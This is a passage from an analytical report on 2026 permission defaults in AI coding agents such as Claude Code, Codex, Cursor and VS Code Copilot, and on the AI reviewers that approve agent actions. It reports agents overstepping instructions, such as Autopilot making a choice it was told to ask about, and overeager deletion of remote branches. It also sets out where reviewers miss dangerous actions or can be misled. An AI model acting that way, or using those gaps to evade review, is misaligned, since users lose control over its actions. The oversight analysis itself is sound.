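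Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts* (2026) compared the levels by having the agent fetch a Microsoft blog post, write a 700-word article about it, find a code repository, and check the word count with scripts. At the Default level, the agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another. At the other two levels, it never stopped for approval. Two tests by one journalist can't establish a typical figure, but they show how many interruptions one menu choice could remove from a fairly short job.

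A further test showed a difference between Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. The user told the agent to stop and ask which repository to link if it found more than one. With Bypass Approvals, the agent asked and waited. With Autopilot, it showed the question, got no immediate reply, and made the choice itself despite the instruction to stop. Anthropic's auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, but Anthropic says Claude still asks when the user's instructions explicitly depend on its asking.

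Autopilot has no automatic reviewer that checks whether the next action is dangerous. An experimental version, Advanced Autopilot, runs a second model on the conversation after each round of work, but only to check whether the task is complete.

### What "enabled by default" meant in VS Code 1.124

On 10 June 2026, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.124* (2026) announced that "Autopilot is now enabled by default in VS Code." This could mean either that Autopilot now appeared in the menu without any setup, or that every new chat now started in it. The second would have been the most drastic change in this record, because agents would have begun running commands without a prompt or a reviewer for everyone who had not changed their settings.

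The evidence strongly favours the first meaning. In March, users of the ordinary release had to turn on `chat.autopilot.enabled` before they could choose Autopilot. The June notes name a different setting, `chat.permissions.default`, which controls the permission level for new chats. In August, Microsoft's settings reference listed its built-in value as `default`, which means Default Approvals. The separate setting that approves all tools in every project was off.

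Microsoft uses "enabled" the same way elsewhere in the reference. The setting `chat.assistedPermissions.enabled` controls whether VS Code's automatic reviewer appears in the permissions menu, but turning it on does not start any chat in that mode. In its summary of the June releases, GitHub (2026) calls Autopilot a permission level and reports improvements to it, but mentions no new starting level. By November, Microsoft's documentation listed Manual permissions as the default and described a warning that appears when a user first selects Autopilot.

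The June notes distinguish between the two settings, and nothing in GitHub's summary suggests that Microsoft started chats in Autopilot in June and reversed the change before August, though this is possible in principle.

Some press accounts confused Autopilot's availability with the starting mode, an easy mistake to make given Microsoft's wording. NTCompatible told readers that "Autopilot runs by default now", which is wrong. Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default smarter agents* reported that the release enabled Autopilot by default for all users, which most readers would take the same way, though the article also mentioned the setting for a user's own default. Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* repeated Microsoft's phrase but described Autopilot as a level that users can pick, which is more accurate. Techzine also presented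 Advanced Autopilot's limit of three rounds as a security measure, but Microsoft said only that the limit was meant to keep the work bounded.

The release still mattered because, from June, a developer who had never opened the settings could see a no-prompt option in a menu next to the chat box and turn it on by clicking once and accepting a warning.

### Automatic reviewers become the default

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview for Team customers, who had to turn it on with a command-line flag or a setting. In the desktop app, it was off until an administrator allowed it. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex 30 days later, also as an option.

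Cursor went further in a shorter time. According to the change history in its documentation, the company withdrew Ask Every Time from new users on 22 May and shipped Auto-review a week later as the "recommended default". The two steps look like a single plan to replace the mode with the most prompts. Auto-review may not have become the default at launch, however. In its launch note of 29 May, Cursor introduced it as a mode users could choose in the settings and did not mention a default. Cursor's engineers have since written that new users start in Auto-review, so the change took effect on 29 May or later.

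Anthropic changed its default eleven weeks after Cursor's launch. On 7 August, it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On the same day, it stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team customers for the extra text that the reviewer processes. A vendor would absorb this cost if it bore a substantial share of the harm from accidents, but also if it simply wanted more people to use the feature, so the decision doesn't show which motive Anthropic had.

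Auto mode stayed optional on the Enterprise plan, for customers who pay through Anthropic's API, and on cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic planned to change those defaults within about a month. Its documentation now ties the change to version 2.1.283 of Claude Code but gives no date.

The date can be estimated from version numbers. Soldani checked his handbook against version 2.1.246 on 26 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, so the version number rose by 76 in 78 days. At a steady pace, version 2.1.283 would have come out in the first days of October, about a month later than Anthropic had planned. Releases may not have been evenly spaced, but the change must have come between Soldani's two checks.

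Claude Code also began to encourage users to leave Manual mode. Since version 2.1.247, released at the end of August or soon after, the usual prompt for a shell command has included the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Developers who had chosen to keep the prompts are now offered a way to turn them off almost every time they are asked to approve a shell command.

The new default adds checks for some users. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one that allows every `python` command, so commands that would have run unchecked in Manual mode go to the reviewer.

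Microsoft joined last, when *Visual Studio Code 1.130* (2026) introduced assisted tool approvals. With this option, a model evaluates the risk of each action, and VS Code asks the user about any action the model doesn't approve. In August, the option was visible by default in the early-access build but not in the ordinary one. *Visual Studio Code 1.147* later let users specify how the model should treat particular actions, but Microsoft hasn't made assisted approvals the default.

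### Where new sessions start in late 2026

| Product | Starting mode | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode: a reviewer decides | Manual mode for unattended runs, some healthcare organisations, and models that auto mode doesn't support |
| Codex | The agent works in a sandbox and asks the user before leaving it | None in this record |
| Cursor | Auto-review for new users | Existing users have to turn it on; cloud agents never ask |
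| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions: the user decides, except for routine read-only commands | Sessions in a separate worktree never ask |

Two of the four products therefore still ask the user by default. Microsoft's documentation lists Codex's usual sandboxed setup as "Default Permissions". A Codex user in this mode probably sees fewer prompts than a Copilot user in Manual permissions, because the sandbox lets more routine work run without approval. Classing both as defaults that ask the user hides this difference.

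VS Code makes an exception for agent sessions that run in a worktree, a second working copy of a project that keeps the agent's edits away from the files the developer has open. These sessions, which VS Code offers in a separate window for managing agents, always use Allow all, the level that runs every action without confirmation. A worktree does not stop a command from deleting other files or sending data over the network, and the terminal sandbox that might prevent this was off by default in August. This is the closest any of the four vendors comes to starting in bypass mode, which is hard to tell from the permissions menu.

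Cursor's cloud agents also run without prompts, but each works on a dedicated machine instead of the developer's computer. An agent's mistakes can still affect any outside service it has access to, but not the developer's personal files.

### Changes in the other direction

The most direct tightening was Microsoft's, in September 2025. The company reported in *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) that users had been turning on automatic approval for everything without thinking hard enough about the consequences. It added a prominent warning and renamed the setting without carrying over anyone's choice, so every user of the old setting had to decide again. The same release made the agent ask before editing system folders, configuration files whose names start with a dot, and files outside the project. It also warned users when the agent tried to fetch internet content with common download commands,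 a frequent route for prompt injection.

The release that added those prompts also let users create allow rules for terminal commands directly from the chat. Microsoft was reducing the effort of routine approvals while making it harder to use the most dangerous setting by accident.

Administrators gained the strongest controls. A week after Autopilot became easier to choose, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced that administrators could disable bypass mode in VS Code and in Copilot's command-line tool. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, nobody lower in the organisation can restore bypass mode once a higher level has disabled it. If an administrator mistypes the setting's value, the command-line tool still disables bypass mode.

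GitHub also lets administrators require approval every time the agent attempts certain actions, such as `git push`. Neither bypass mode nor an earlier approval from the user satisfies this requirement. A user's own rules are weaker, because in current Copilot sessions VS Code can run a read-only or sandboxed command without asking, even if the user has set a rule requiring approval for it. Microsoft warns users not to treat approval rules as a substitute for the sandbox.

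These controls don't always lead to more prompts. A GitHub administrator can make "Allow all" the starting mode for a whole company. Anthropic let Enterprise administrators make auto mode their default before making it the default itself. Organisations got the power to choose, as the market models predict for customers who can see the risk and bargain over it.

Anthropic kept Manual mode as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data. From version 2.1.302, unattended runs also start in Manual mode if the developer hasn't chosen a mode. Before that version, some of them could start in auto mode. Nobody is there to answer prompts during an unattended run, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged approval in advance. Claude Code also ignores instructions in a project's settings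 files to start in auto or bypass mode, so a shared project can't select either mode for the people who download it.

By default, Cursor's agent can read files anywhere on the computer without asking. In October, Cursor added an optional setting that lets the agent read only the project's files without asking. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can impose this limit on everyone in a team.

The looser defaults in Claude Code and Cursor applied to individual users who hadn't chosen any settings, while most of the tighter controls helped only people who looked for them or whose employer had an administrator to do so. The clear exceptions are Microsoft's September 2025 changes and Anthropic's change to unattended runs.

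The prompts that survived are mostly for riskier actions. VS Code's built-in rules let common read-only commands run but require approval for commands that delete files, stop other programs, download content or change file permissions. Cursor has separate protections that can force a prompt before the agent deletes a file, changes one outside the project or uses a browser. Keeping these prompts fits the approval-fatigue explanation better than one based only on competition to reduce interruptions. Claude Code's mode for accepting edits is an exception, because it lets the agent delete files inside the project without asking.

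### Did the vendors follow one another?

Four automatic reviewers appeared in 120 days: Anthropic's on 24 March, OpenAI's on 23 April, Cursor's on 29 May, and Microsoft's on 22 July. Imitation could explain the sequence, but so could parallel work or a shared improvement in AI models.

A simple calculation shows how little the clustering proves. Suppose that four vendors each launch a reviewer on a random day within some period, independently of one another. If 120 days is a fraction r of that period, the chance that all four launches fall within 120 days of each other is

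4r³ − 3r⁴.

For a period of a year, the chance is about 11%, which is low enough to suggest some connection. For half a year, it is about 58%. The right period depends on when a good reviewer first became practical, and if that happened late, the timing is itself a common cause. Cheap, fast models are an obvious candidate for what made reviewers practical. Cursor was able to build its reviewer on its rivals' models, using a small one from Google with a small one from Anthropic as the fallback.

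The speed of the launches also doesn't show whether the companies were reacting to each other. Claude Code's version number went up about once a day in the autumn, and VS Code moved to weekly releases in March. Companies that release this often can copy a menu or a mode within a month. Building and testing a reviewer from scratch in 30 days would be harder, so OpenAI had probably begun work on its reviewer before Anthropic's launch. OpenAI publishes Codex's source code, including the reviewer's policy, so the dated history of those files could show when the work started.

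The differences between the designs suggest that each vendor built on what it already had. OpenAI kept its sandbox and put a reviewer at its boundary. Cursor checks its list of allowed commands first, then tries the sandbox, and uses the reviewer for the rest. Anthropic's auto mode works with or without a sandbox. These differences don't rule out copying the idea. Cursor also named its feature "Auto-review" five weeks after OpenAI used that name, though the name is so descriptive that the two companies could easily have chosen it independently.

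The clearest sign of imitation is in the settings that let administrators block a mode. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it told administrators they could block it by setting `disableAutoMode` to `"disable"`. In June, GitHub's control for bypass mode took the same slightly odd form, with `disableBypassPermissionsMode` set to `"disable"`. GitHub's more detailed rules also resemble Claude Code's. Both products apply rules that deny an action first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow it. A rule about pushing code is `Bash(git push *)` in Claude Code and `Shell(git push *)` in GitHub's product, which also accepts `Bash` as a "compatibility alias". GitHub probably wanted administrators to be able to reuse their Claude Code rules.

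Vendors make it easier to switch in other ways too. VS Code reads the instruction files that developers write for Claude Code, and Claude Code can read the more general files that several rival agents use. Developers can also run Claude and Codex inside VS Code. These features show that the vendors watch one another and want each other's customers. But the feature that GitHub most visibly borrowed lets employers restrain agents, so competition can also spread controls.

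The defaults are a stricter test than the available options, because a vendor that feared losing users to a rival with fewer prompts would have to match both. Anthropic's change came 77 days after Cursor's launch and could have been a response to it. OpenAI and Microsoft had not followed by November, almost six months after that launch. OpenAI's sandbox already spares users many prompts, so it had fewer left to remove. Microsoft is the clearest case of a vendor that offered nearly every option its rivals did but still asked the user by default.

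Microsoft's choice also weakens the idea that better models were enough to change the defaults. Copilot users can choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The same Claude model can start in auto mode in Claude Code but with Manual permissions in Copilot, so the difference must come from the company that sets the default, its reviewer, or its customers.

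## How automatic reviewers replace the permission prompt

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each use a second AI model to review actions in place of the user, but the three reviewers check different actions and use different information. The command in the branch-deletion incident that Anthropic logged illustrates the difference. The user had only asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

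### Claude Code

Claude Code first applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules. If no rule matches, it allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, because the user can check those edits later in version control. Edits to certain protected locations still need review.

Deleting branches on a server fits none of these categories, so the command goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. So do most other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. The command runs unless the model objects, in which case the model reviews the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

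The built-in rules that Willison quoted at launch required the classifier to block the deletion of remote branches. A user can lift most blocks by asking for the specific action, but "clean up old branches" is too vague. Anthropic expects the classifier to stop a remote deletion after that request, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. A request to delete one named branch from the server would probably be enough. No request lifts the block on sending private data outside, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

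At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve a command, and removed the output because it can contain prompt injections. In Anthropic's tests, adding both made the classifier worse at handling overeager actions. The classifier had the fewest misses when it received only the commands, but it then blocked actions that users had explicitly requested.

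Under this design, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. In the branch example, it could read the command that listed the branches but not its output. Anthropic has since added some context, including the project's standing instructions to the agent and, before a command that might discard work, whether the project has uncommitted changes. A separate scanner checks the output the agent reads and adds a warning if it looks like a prompt injection.

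An agent can also delegate part of a job to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. The classifier therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, then that agent's actions, and finally its work and report.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. If the command would have deleted branches, for example, the agent might delete only the local ones or ask which ones the user meant. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

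At the launch false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would take about 5,000 actions to produce 20 false alarms, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, but by November 2026 it refused the action and let the agent continue.

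### Codex

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that every program the agent starts, including git and package managers, works under the same limits. The network is off, so the command to delete branches can't reach the server, and the agent has to request permission to run it outside the sandbox. The agent would need permission even to fetch an up-to-date list of the server's branches.

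By default, Codex sends permission requests to the user. When Auto-review is on, it sends them to a separate Codex agent that only approves or refuses them. Trębacz and colleagues separated the two roles because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the boundary as another obstacle.

The reviewer sorts requests by risk, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and critical actions are never allowed. OpenAI doesn't discuss the branch example, but its policy targets destructive actions that are hard to undo, so a vague request would probably not be enough authorisation.

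Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives the output of relevant earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. It could therefore take into account which branches the agent had found. OpenAI also lets the reviewer look up missing facts without changing anything, but it rarely does. The drawback is that the reviewer also reads material that might contain a prompt injection.

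After the reviewer refuses an action, the agent must find a substantially safer method or stop and ask. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of exactly that action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears in the permissions menu, according to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese version of its permissions page.

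### Cursor

If no allow rule covers a command, Cursor tries to run it in the sandbox before sending it to the classifier. Cursor says the sandbox can reach GitHub and several other code-hosting sites by default. If the command to delete branches has everything it needs inside the sandbox, it runs there without review. The sandbox protects the developer's machine, but it doesn't check what a command does to a server it is allowed to contact. Users can shorten the list of sites. If a command then fails because of the sandbox's limits, the classifier reviews it before the agent can run it outside the sandbox.

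Cursor's classifier can open files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak give the example of `python script.py`, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. They were surprised to find that models set to reason less were not always faster. A model that had trouble interpreting the policy could take longer to produce a worse answer.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else. If the agent decides that the original action still makes sense, Cursor shows the user a prompt.

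### What escapes review, and what users can change

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review | Cursor, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without AI review | Reads, searches, edits inside the project, and commands under narrow allow rules | Everything the sandbox permits, and commands under the user's allow rules | Calls on the allowlist, commands that can run in the sandbox, and edits inside the project |
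| Information the reviewer uses | User's messages, most commands, project instructions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, commands and their output | Current request, custom instructions, files it opens |
| Response to repeated blocks | Returns to prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | No published limit |
| What still prompts the user | Ask rules, some connected services, the first read outside the project | Permission to control desktop apps | Deleting files, using a browser or changing files outside the project, if those protections are on |

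None of the three reviewers checks an ordinary edit inside the project when the agent makes it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an outside test of auto mode, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported and attributed it particularly to unreviewed edits. Anthropic's classifier now catches some harmful edits later, by checking whether a commit or push would expose secrets.

All three vendors let users write instructions to the reviewer in ordinary language. Claude Code users can list the servers and storage they trust, and describe other actions to block or allow. By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories already linked to it, so another repository in the same company counts as external until someone lists it. Codex users can rewrite the reviewer's policy, although an organisation's version takes precedence. Cursor users can write instructions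 such as "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first."

A company can't rely on such text alone to bind its staff, because in Claude Code a developer's own allow entry can override most of the blocks the company has described to the classifier. For prohibitions that developers can't override, Anthropic tells administrators to use deny rules, which take effect before the classifier. Users who worry about gaps in their own allow rules can suspend those rules in auto mode and send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds a short wait for each command.

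### The vendors' launch figures

At launch, Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier on three sets of actions. Its own employees supplied both sets of real ones.

| Test | Number of actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real actions | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

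The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 but increased the number of dangerous actions let through. Anthropic could have missed fewer of them by using the strict first stage alone. It chose the version that blocks the agent less often, even though a false alarm normally makes the agent retry and doesn't interrupt the user.

The 17% corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

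OpenAI's launch figures for Auto-review mainly measure how rarely it interrupts people. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have required 720 prompts instead of three, which fits the company's claim that Auto-review stops for a human roughly 200 times less often. That ratio doesn't measure how often the reviewer approved dangerous actions.

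Trębacz and colleagues tested safety largely on synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt-injection test, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer let through most of the cases it missed because it judged them not serious enough, and their researchers often agreed. They give no sample sizes for these tests.

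In a test for false alarms, the reviewer accepted 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. The test treats the user's approval as the right answer, but according to the post that reports the result, users approve commands they don't understand.

The miss rates of 9.7% for OpenAI's reviewer and 17% for Anthropic's can't be compared reliably, because one company invented its overeager cases, the other collected real ones, and nobody knows which set was harder. Comparing the rates of blocked actions depends on which actions are counted. Codex's seven denials are about 1% of the actions its reviewer examined, which is more than Anthropic's 0.4%, but only 0.07% of all the actions in the illustration. Some of the seven may also have been correct. A fair ranking would test both products on the same actions and count the sandbox as part of Codex.

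Cursor published less about accuracy. Gomes and McPeak began with roughly 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions, removed duplicates, and labelled 6,122 examples. They then added synthetic cases, such as reading secrets or touching production data. In use, the classifier blocked around 4% of the actions it reviewed, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode were interrupted at least once. Gomes and McPeak report no miss rate, so their figures show that the system is convenient but not how many dangerous actions it stops.

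Speed and cost also limit how good a reviewer can be. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and the user's intentions, but Cursor chose small models because every reviewed action has to wait for an answer. A vendor competing on speed therefore has a reason to accept a somewhat weaker reviewer.

The launch figures describe older versions of the reviewers. Anthropic has since moved its classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. In August 2026, Anthropic reported tests in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This figure does not update the 17% miss rate for overeager actions, because the attacks were deliberately malicious. Anthropic also reported that its classifier compared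 favourably with human reviewers and with Codex, but noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review since the Codex test.

### AI review or fixed limits

A reviewer with a low miss rate can still miss the next dangerous command. Willison made this objection on the day Anthropic launched auto mode, writing that he remained unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. A sandbox with the network off blocks every upload, whatever the agent has read. An AI reviewer may allow an action on one run and block it on another. Gomes and McPeak searched for such cases in their own classifier and used them to find places where its instructions were too vague.

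Willison also objected to a default rule that lets the agent install packages the project already lists. Auto mode therefore offers little protection if an attacker has compromised one of them. He pointed to an attack on the LiteLLM package that same morning.

The main argument for an AI reviewer is that fixed limits don't account for what the user wants. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. In OpenAI's illustration, a sandbox without exceptions would have stopped all 720 actions that needed to leave it, including the 713 the reviewer approved. OpenAI advises users to reduce requests to leave the sandbox by adjusting it to their normal work before they loosen the reviewer's policy. A fixed limit also permits everything inside it, so Cursor's sandbox might let an agent delete a colleague's branches.

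Combining an automatic reviewer with a sandbox helps, but it is less secure than a sandbox alone. Once the Codex reviewer approves a request, the command runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox offers no protection if the reviewer was wrong. Claude Code makes a narrower exception when users turn on both its sandbox and auto mode. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the classifier reviews the command and the sites together, and approval allows access to only those sites, for that command only.

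Like other forms of AI review, the classifier can fail to enforce instructions given in conversation. If a user tells Claude Code not to push, the classifier blocks pushes, but it can lose that instruction when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A deny rule stays in force even after the conversation is condensed.

The vendors accept that their reviewers have limits. In its launch notice, Cursor called Auto-review "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommended the allowlist to anyone who needs strict control. Microsoft had described User Account Control in similar words in 2009. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI's own testers misled its reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues were working on solutions but didn't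 expect this kind of system to provide fixed guarantees. They also warned against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

In August, Willison wrote that he wanted to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A later entry under his "claude-code" tag describes one arrangement, in which the agent stays outside a dedicated sandbox and the code it executes runs inside. The sandbox limits the damage the code can do, and no model has to judge each command. It doesn't help determine whether the agent has chosen the right branches to delete, because deleting them requires access to the shared server.

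## What users ask for in forums and issue trackers

Developers who tire of prompts often complain in the vendor's own forum, and some name a rival they would like the vendor to copy. Their posts are direct evidence that users compare coding agents by how often they interrupt. A complaint about prompts can ask for any of four things:

- A looser default removes prompts for everyone who hasn't chosen a permission mode.
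- An optional bypass removes them only for users who turn it on.
- A setting that works as labelled removes prompts the user has already switched off.
- Finer control lets users choose more exactly which actions need approval.

Among eleven posts that compare a product with its rivals while asking for fewer prompts, none asks for a looser default.

### Posts that name a rival

Six of the posts concern Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in coding agent. Its "Always Proceed" setting is meant to let the agent run terminal commands without asking, but in early 2026 many users found that it still asked. In *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), a user who had tried six ways to stop the prompts asked Google for a single switch like Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. A bug report from the end of February, *"Always Proceed" Terminal Command Setting Has No Effect* (2026),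 listed "Competitive disadvantage vs. Cursor" among the effects of the fault, because Cursor followed its users' settings. Another user wrote in *Always Run doesn't always run* that the problem alone made Codex and Claude "10x better", since they could work for hours unattended.

*Any horizon for the always run/always accept bug fix?* pointed to Claude Code and asked for one button to override every prompt, with finer choices added later. *[Feature Request] Zero-Approval "Fast Mode" for Iterative Agent* compared Antigravity with VS Code's Autopilot and described Antigravity as much slower when the agent had to compile code and fix the errors repeatedly. In *Allow list not respected at all*, shteren wrote that "every other agentic IDE" (code editor with an agent) had no trouble following an allow list.

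In *How to Give Full Permisssions in Repo*, a Codex user wanted to skip prompts inside one project without opening up the whole computer, and wrote, "Seemed so easy with Claude Code." Another participant recommended full access, which gives Codex the wider reach the user wanted to avoid. In *Codex VSCode Extension*, a user praised the model but regretted not using Copilot after having to approve 23 commands to get one question answered.

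In *"Skip permissions" mode?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user tired of dozens of permission requests asked for something like Claude Code's bypass. Cursor received a similar request about its agent in IntelliJ IDEA, a JetBrains editor. When GitHub previewed Copilot's agent mode, a user asked for automatic execution like that of Cursor or Windsurf, another AI code editor, with an option to let a model decide.

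| Product | Rival named | Request | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Claude Code | Working setting; optional bypass | Would file a feature request |
| Antigravity | Cursor | Working setting | Investigating |
| Antigravity | Codex and Claude | Working setting or a bypass | Passed to internal teams |
| Antigravity | Claude Code | Working setting; optional bypass; finer control later | None visible |
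| Antigravity | VS Code's Autopilot | Optional bypass | None visible |
| Antigravity | "Every other agentic IDE" | Working setting | Passed to engineers |
| Codex | Claude Code | Bypass limited to one project | None visible |
| Codex | Copilot | Working setting | None visible |
| Unnamed, on Apple's forum | Claude Code | Optional bypass | None visible |
| Cursor in IntelliJ | Claude | Optional bypass or finer control | Passed to the team, with no date |
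| Copilot | Cursor and Windsurf | Optional bypass or automatic reviewer | None visible |

Claude or Claude Code is the example in six of the eleven posts, and none of the eleven is addressed to Anthropic.

Users who cite Claude Code mostly want a working switch to turn prompts off, like its bypass mode. In February 2026, Claude Code still asked before most edits and commands by default. Requests like these give a vendor reason to offer a bypass mode and make it easy to reach, as Microsoft did in March. They explain much less about why Cursor and Anthropic changed their defaults. Forums may also under-represent people who would benefit from a looser default, since anyone who knows the settings well enough to complain about them can usually change them.

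### Settings that ignored the user

Six of the eleven posts come from threads about a setting that didn't work. The main Antigravity thread, *[Bug] Antigravity still ask permission even command is already on allowed list*, began with a user whose allow list contained an asterisk, which should match any command. Antigravity still asked for permission before converting the text encoding of a log file. Another user found that it stopped at almost every command containing a pipe or a redirection, the symbols that send a command's output to another command or a file.

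In *Auto execution set to "always proceed" does not behave as expected*, a user accepted that Google had reasons to be cautious, but asked it to either rename the setting or add a truly unrestricted option. Google could have met that request by renaming the setting, without removing any prompts.

A complaint about excessive caution can be partly about a poor interface. In *Cursor arbitrarily blocking commands* (December 2025), jrista protested against a "nanny-IDE" because Cursor offered no button for adding harmless commands to the allow list. A Cursor employee sympathised, saying "I love YOLO (run everything) mode myself", and explained that users could type commands into the list by hand. jrista hadn't known this, partly because the input box took so long to respond.

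Faulty settings can also reduce safety by leading users to choose broader ones. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer wrote more than 80 allow rules for Claude Code and spent a week adjusting them. Claude Code still asked for approval of lines that chained several commands, so the developer replaced the detailed rules with a broad one. *Getting YOLO mode in GitHub Copilot with VS Code* (2025) also describes unreliable automatic approval, although that developer worked in a container where the worst likely outcome was damage to one private repository.

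In *"Always Proceed" is not working for "Terminal Command Auto Execution" setting*, a Google employee confirmed the Antigravity fault and suggested an unofficial workaround that clicked the approval buttons automatically. This workaround can approve commands the user meant to review. In *Agent Mode keeps asking approval for changes*, Cursor users found they could stop unwanted prompts by letting the agent edit files outside the project, though one who did so was "definitely not happy" with the solution. These users gave up protection even though neither vendor had loosened a default.

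### What vendors answered, and what changed

Google sent the user who had warned of a disadvantage against Cursor the same two sentences, word for word, that it sent users who had not mentioned a competitor. It thanked them for raising the issue, said its engineers were investigating, and asked for patience.

In April 2026, a user reported in *"Always run" permission ignored for terminal commands* that version 1.22.2 had fixed the problem, except for prompts about web addresses. Google replied that the reported issue should now be resolved. This counts as user influence because Google connected the change to the report. However, the change repaired an existing option, and Google didn't mention any competitors.

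Complaints about confirmation prompts continued after Antigravity 2.0. One user asked in *AntiGravity AllowList doesn't work* how long the product would take "to graduate from nagware", and a Google employee answered that they couldn't reproduce the problem. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a user named x43, who already worked in a sandboxed environment, suggested an automatic reviewer as one solution. Google replied with instructions for granting every permission, including the one for commands outside the sandbox. Some users suspected that Google kept the prompts deliberately, to save computing power or avoid legal liability, but they offered no evidence.

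Cursor came closest to acknowledging pressure from a rival. In *Add a 'Brave' mode to the IntelliJ IDEA Cursor ACP plugin*, users explained that allow rules matched only the exact command, so they almost never applied twice. One user complained about having to approve `pwd`, which only shows the current folder. Cursor's staff first replied that they had not prioritised a mode without approvals. After a user described Claude's modes, an employee passed the example to the team and called their presence in the same editor "a good argument". JetBrains's documentation lists both an automatic and a bypass mode for Claude.

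The employee gave no date for a change. A later bug report, *ACP*, describes a July 2026 version of Cursor's agent in which Auto-review still didn't work through the connection that JetBrains' editors use. So Cursor had accepted the comparison but had not acted on it, at least by then.

Cursor did respond to bug reports. In December 2025, its staff answered complaints about repeated edit prompts with several patches and explained which versions contained a fix for worktrees. Some users still saw the prompts in later versions. When Cursor announced Auto-review five months later, it did not cite user requests or competitors.

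GitHub sometimes replied that the requested option already existed. Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025) reports that when a user joked about clicking "Continue" like a full-time job, Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, pointed to the experimental setting that approves every tool.

Another request apparently led to a change. FixGraph's *Auto-approve terminal command execution in Copilot Agent Mode* (2026) reproduces a user's request for VS Code to run trusted commands without confirmation, especially repetitive or non-destructive ones. The request is labeled "on-release-notes", which suggests that Microsoft delivered the feature and connected it to the request. The user wanted finer control and didn't mention a competing product. The evidence that the earlier request for execution like Cursor's had an influence is weaker,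 because only timing connects it to the automatic-approval setting that VS Code gained in spring 2025.

Google's repair, Cursor's patches and probably Microsoft's feature were therefore responses to users. None of the three companies gave a rival's behaviour as the reason.

### Fewer prompts without wider access

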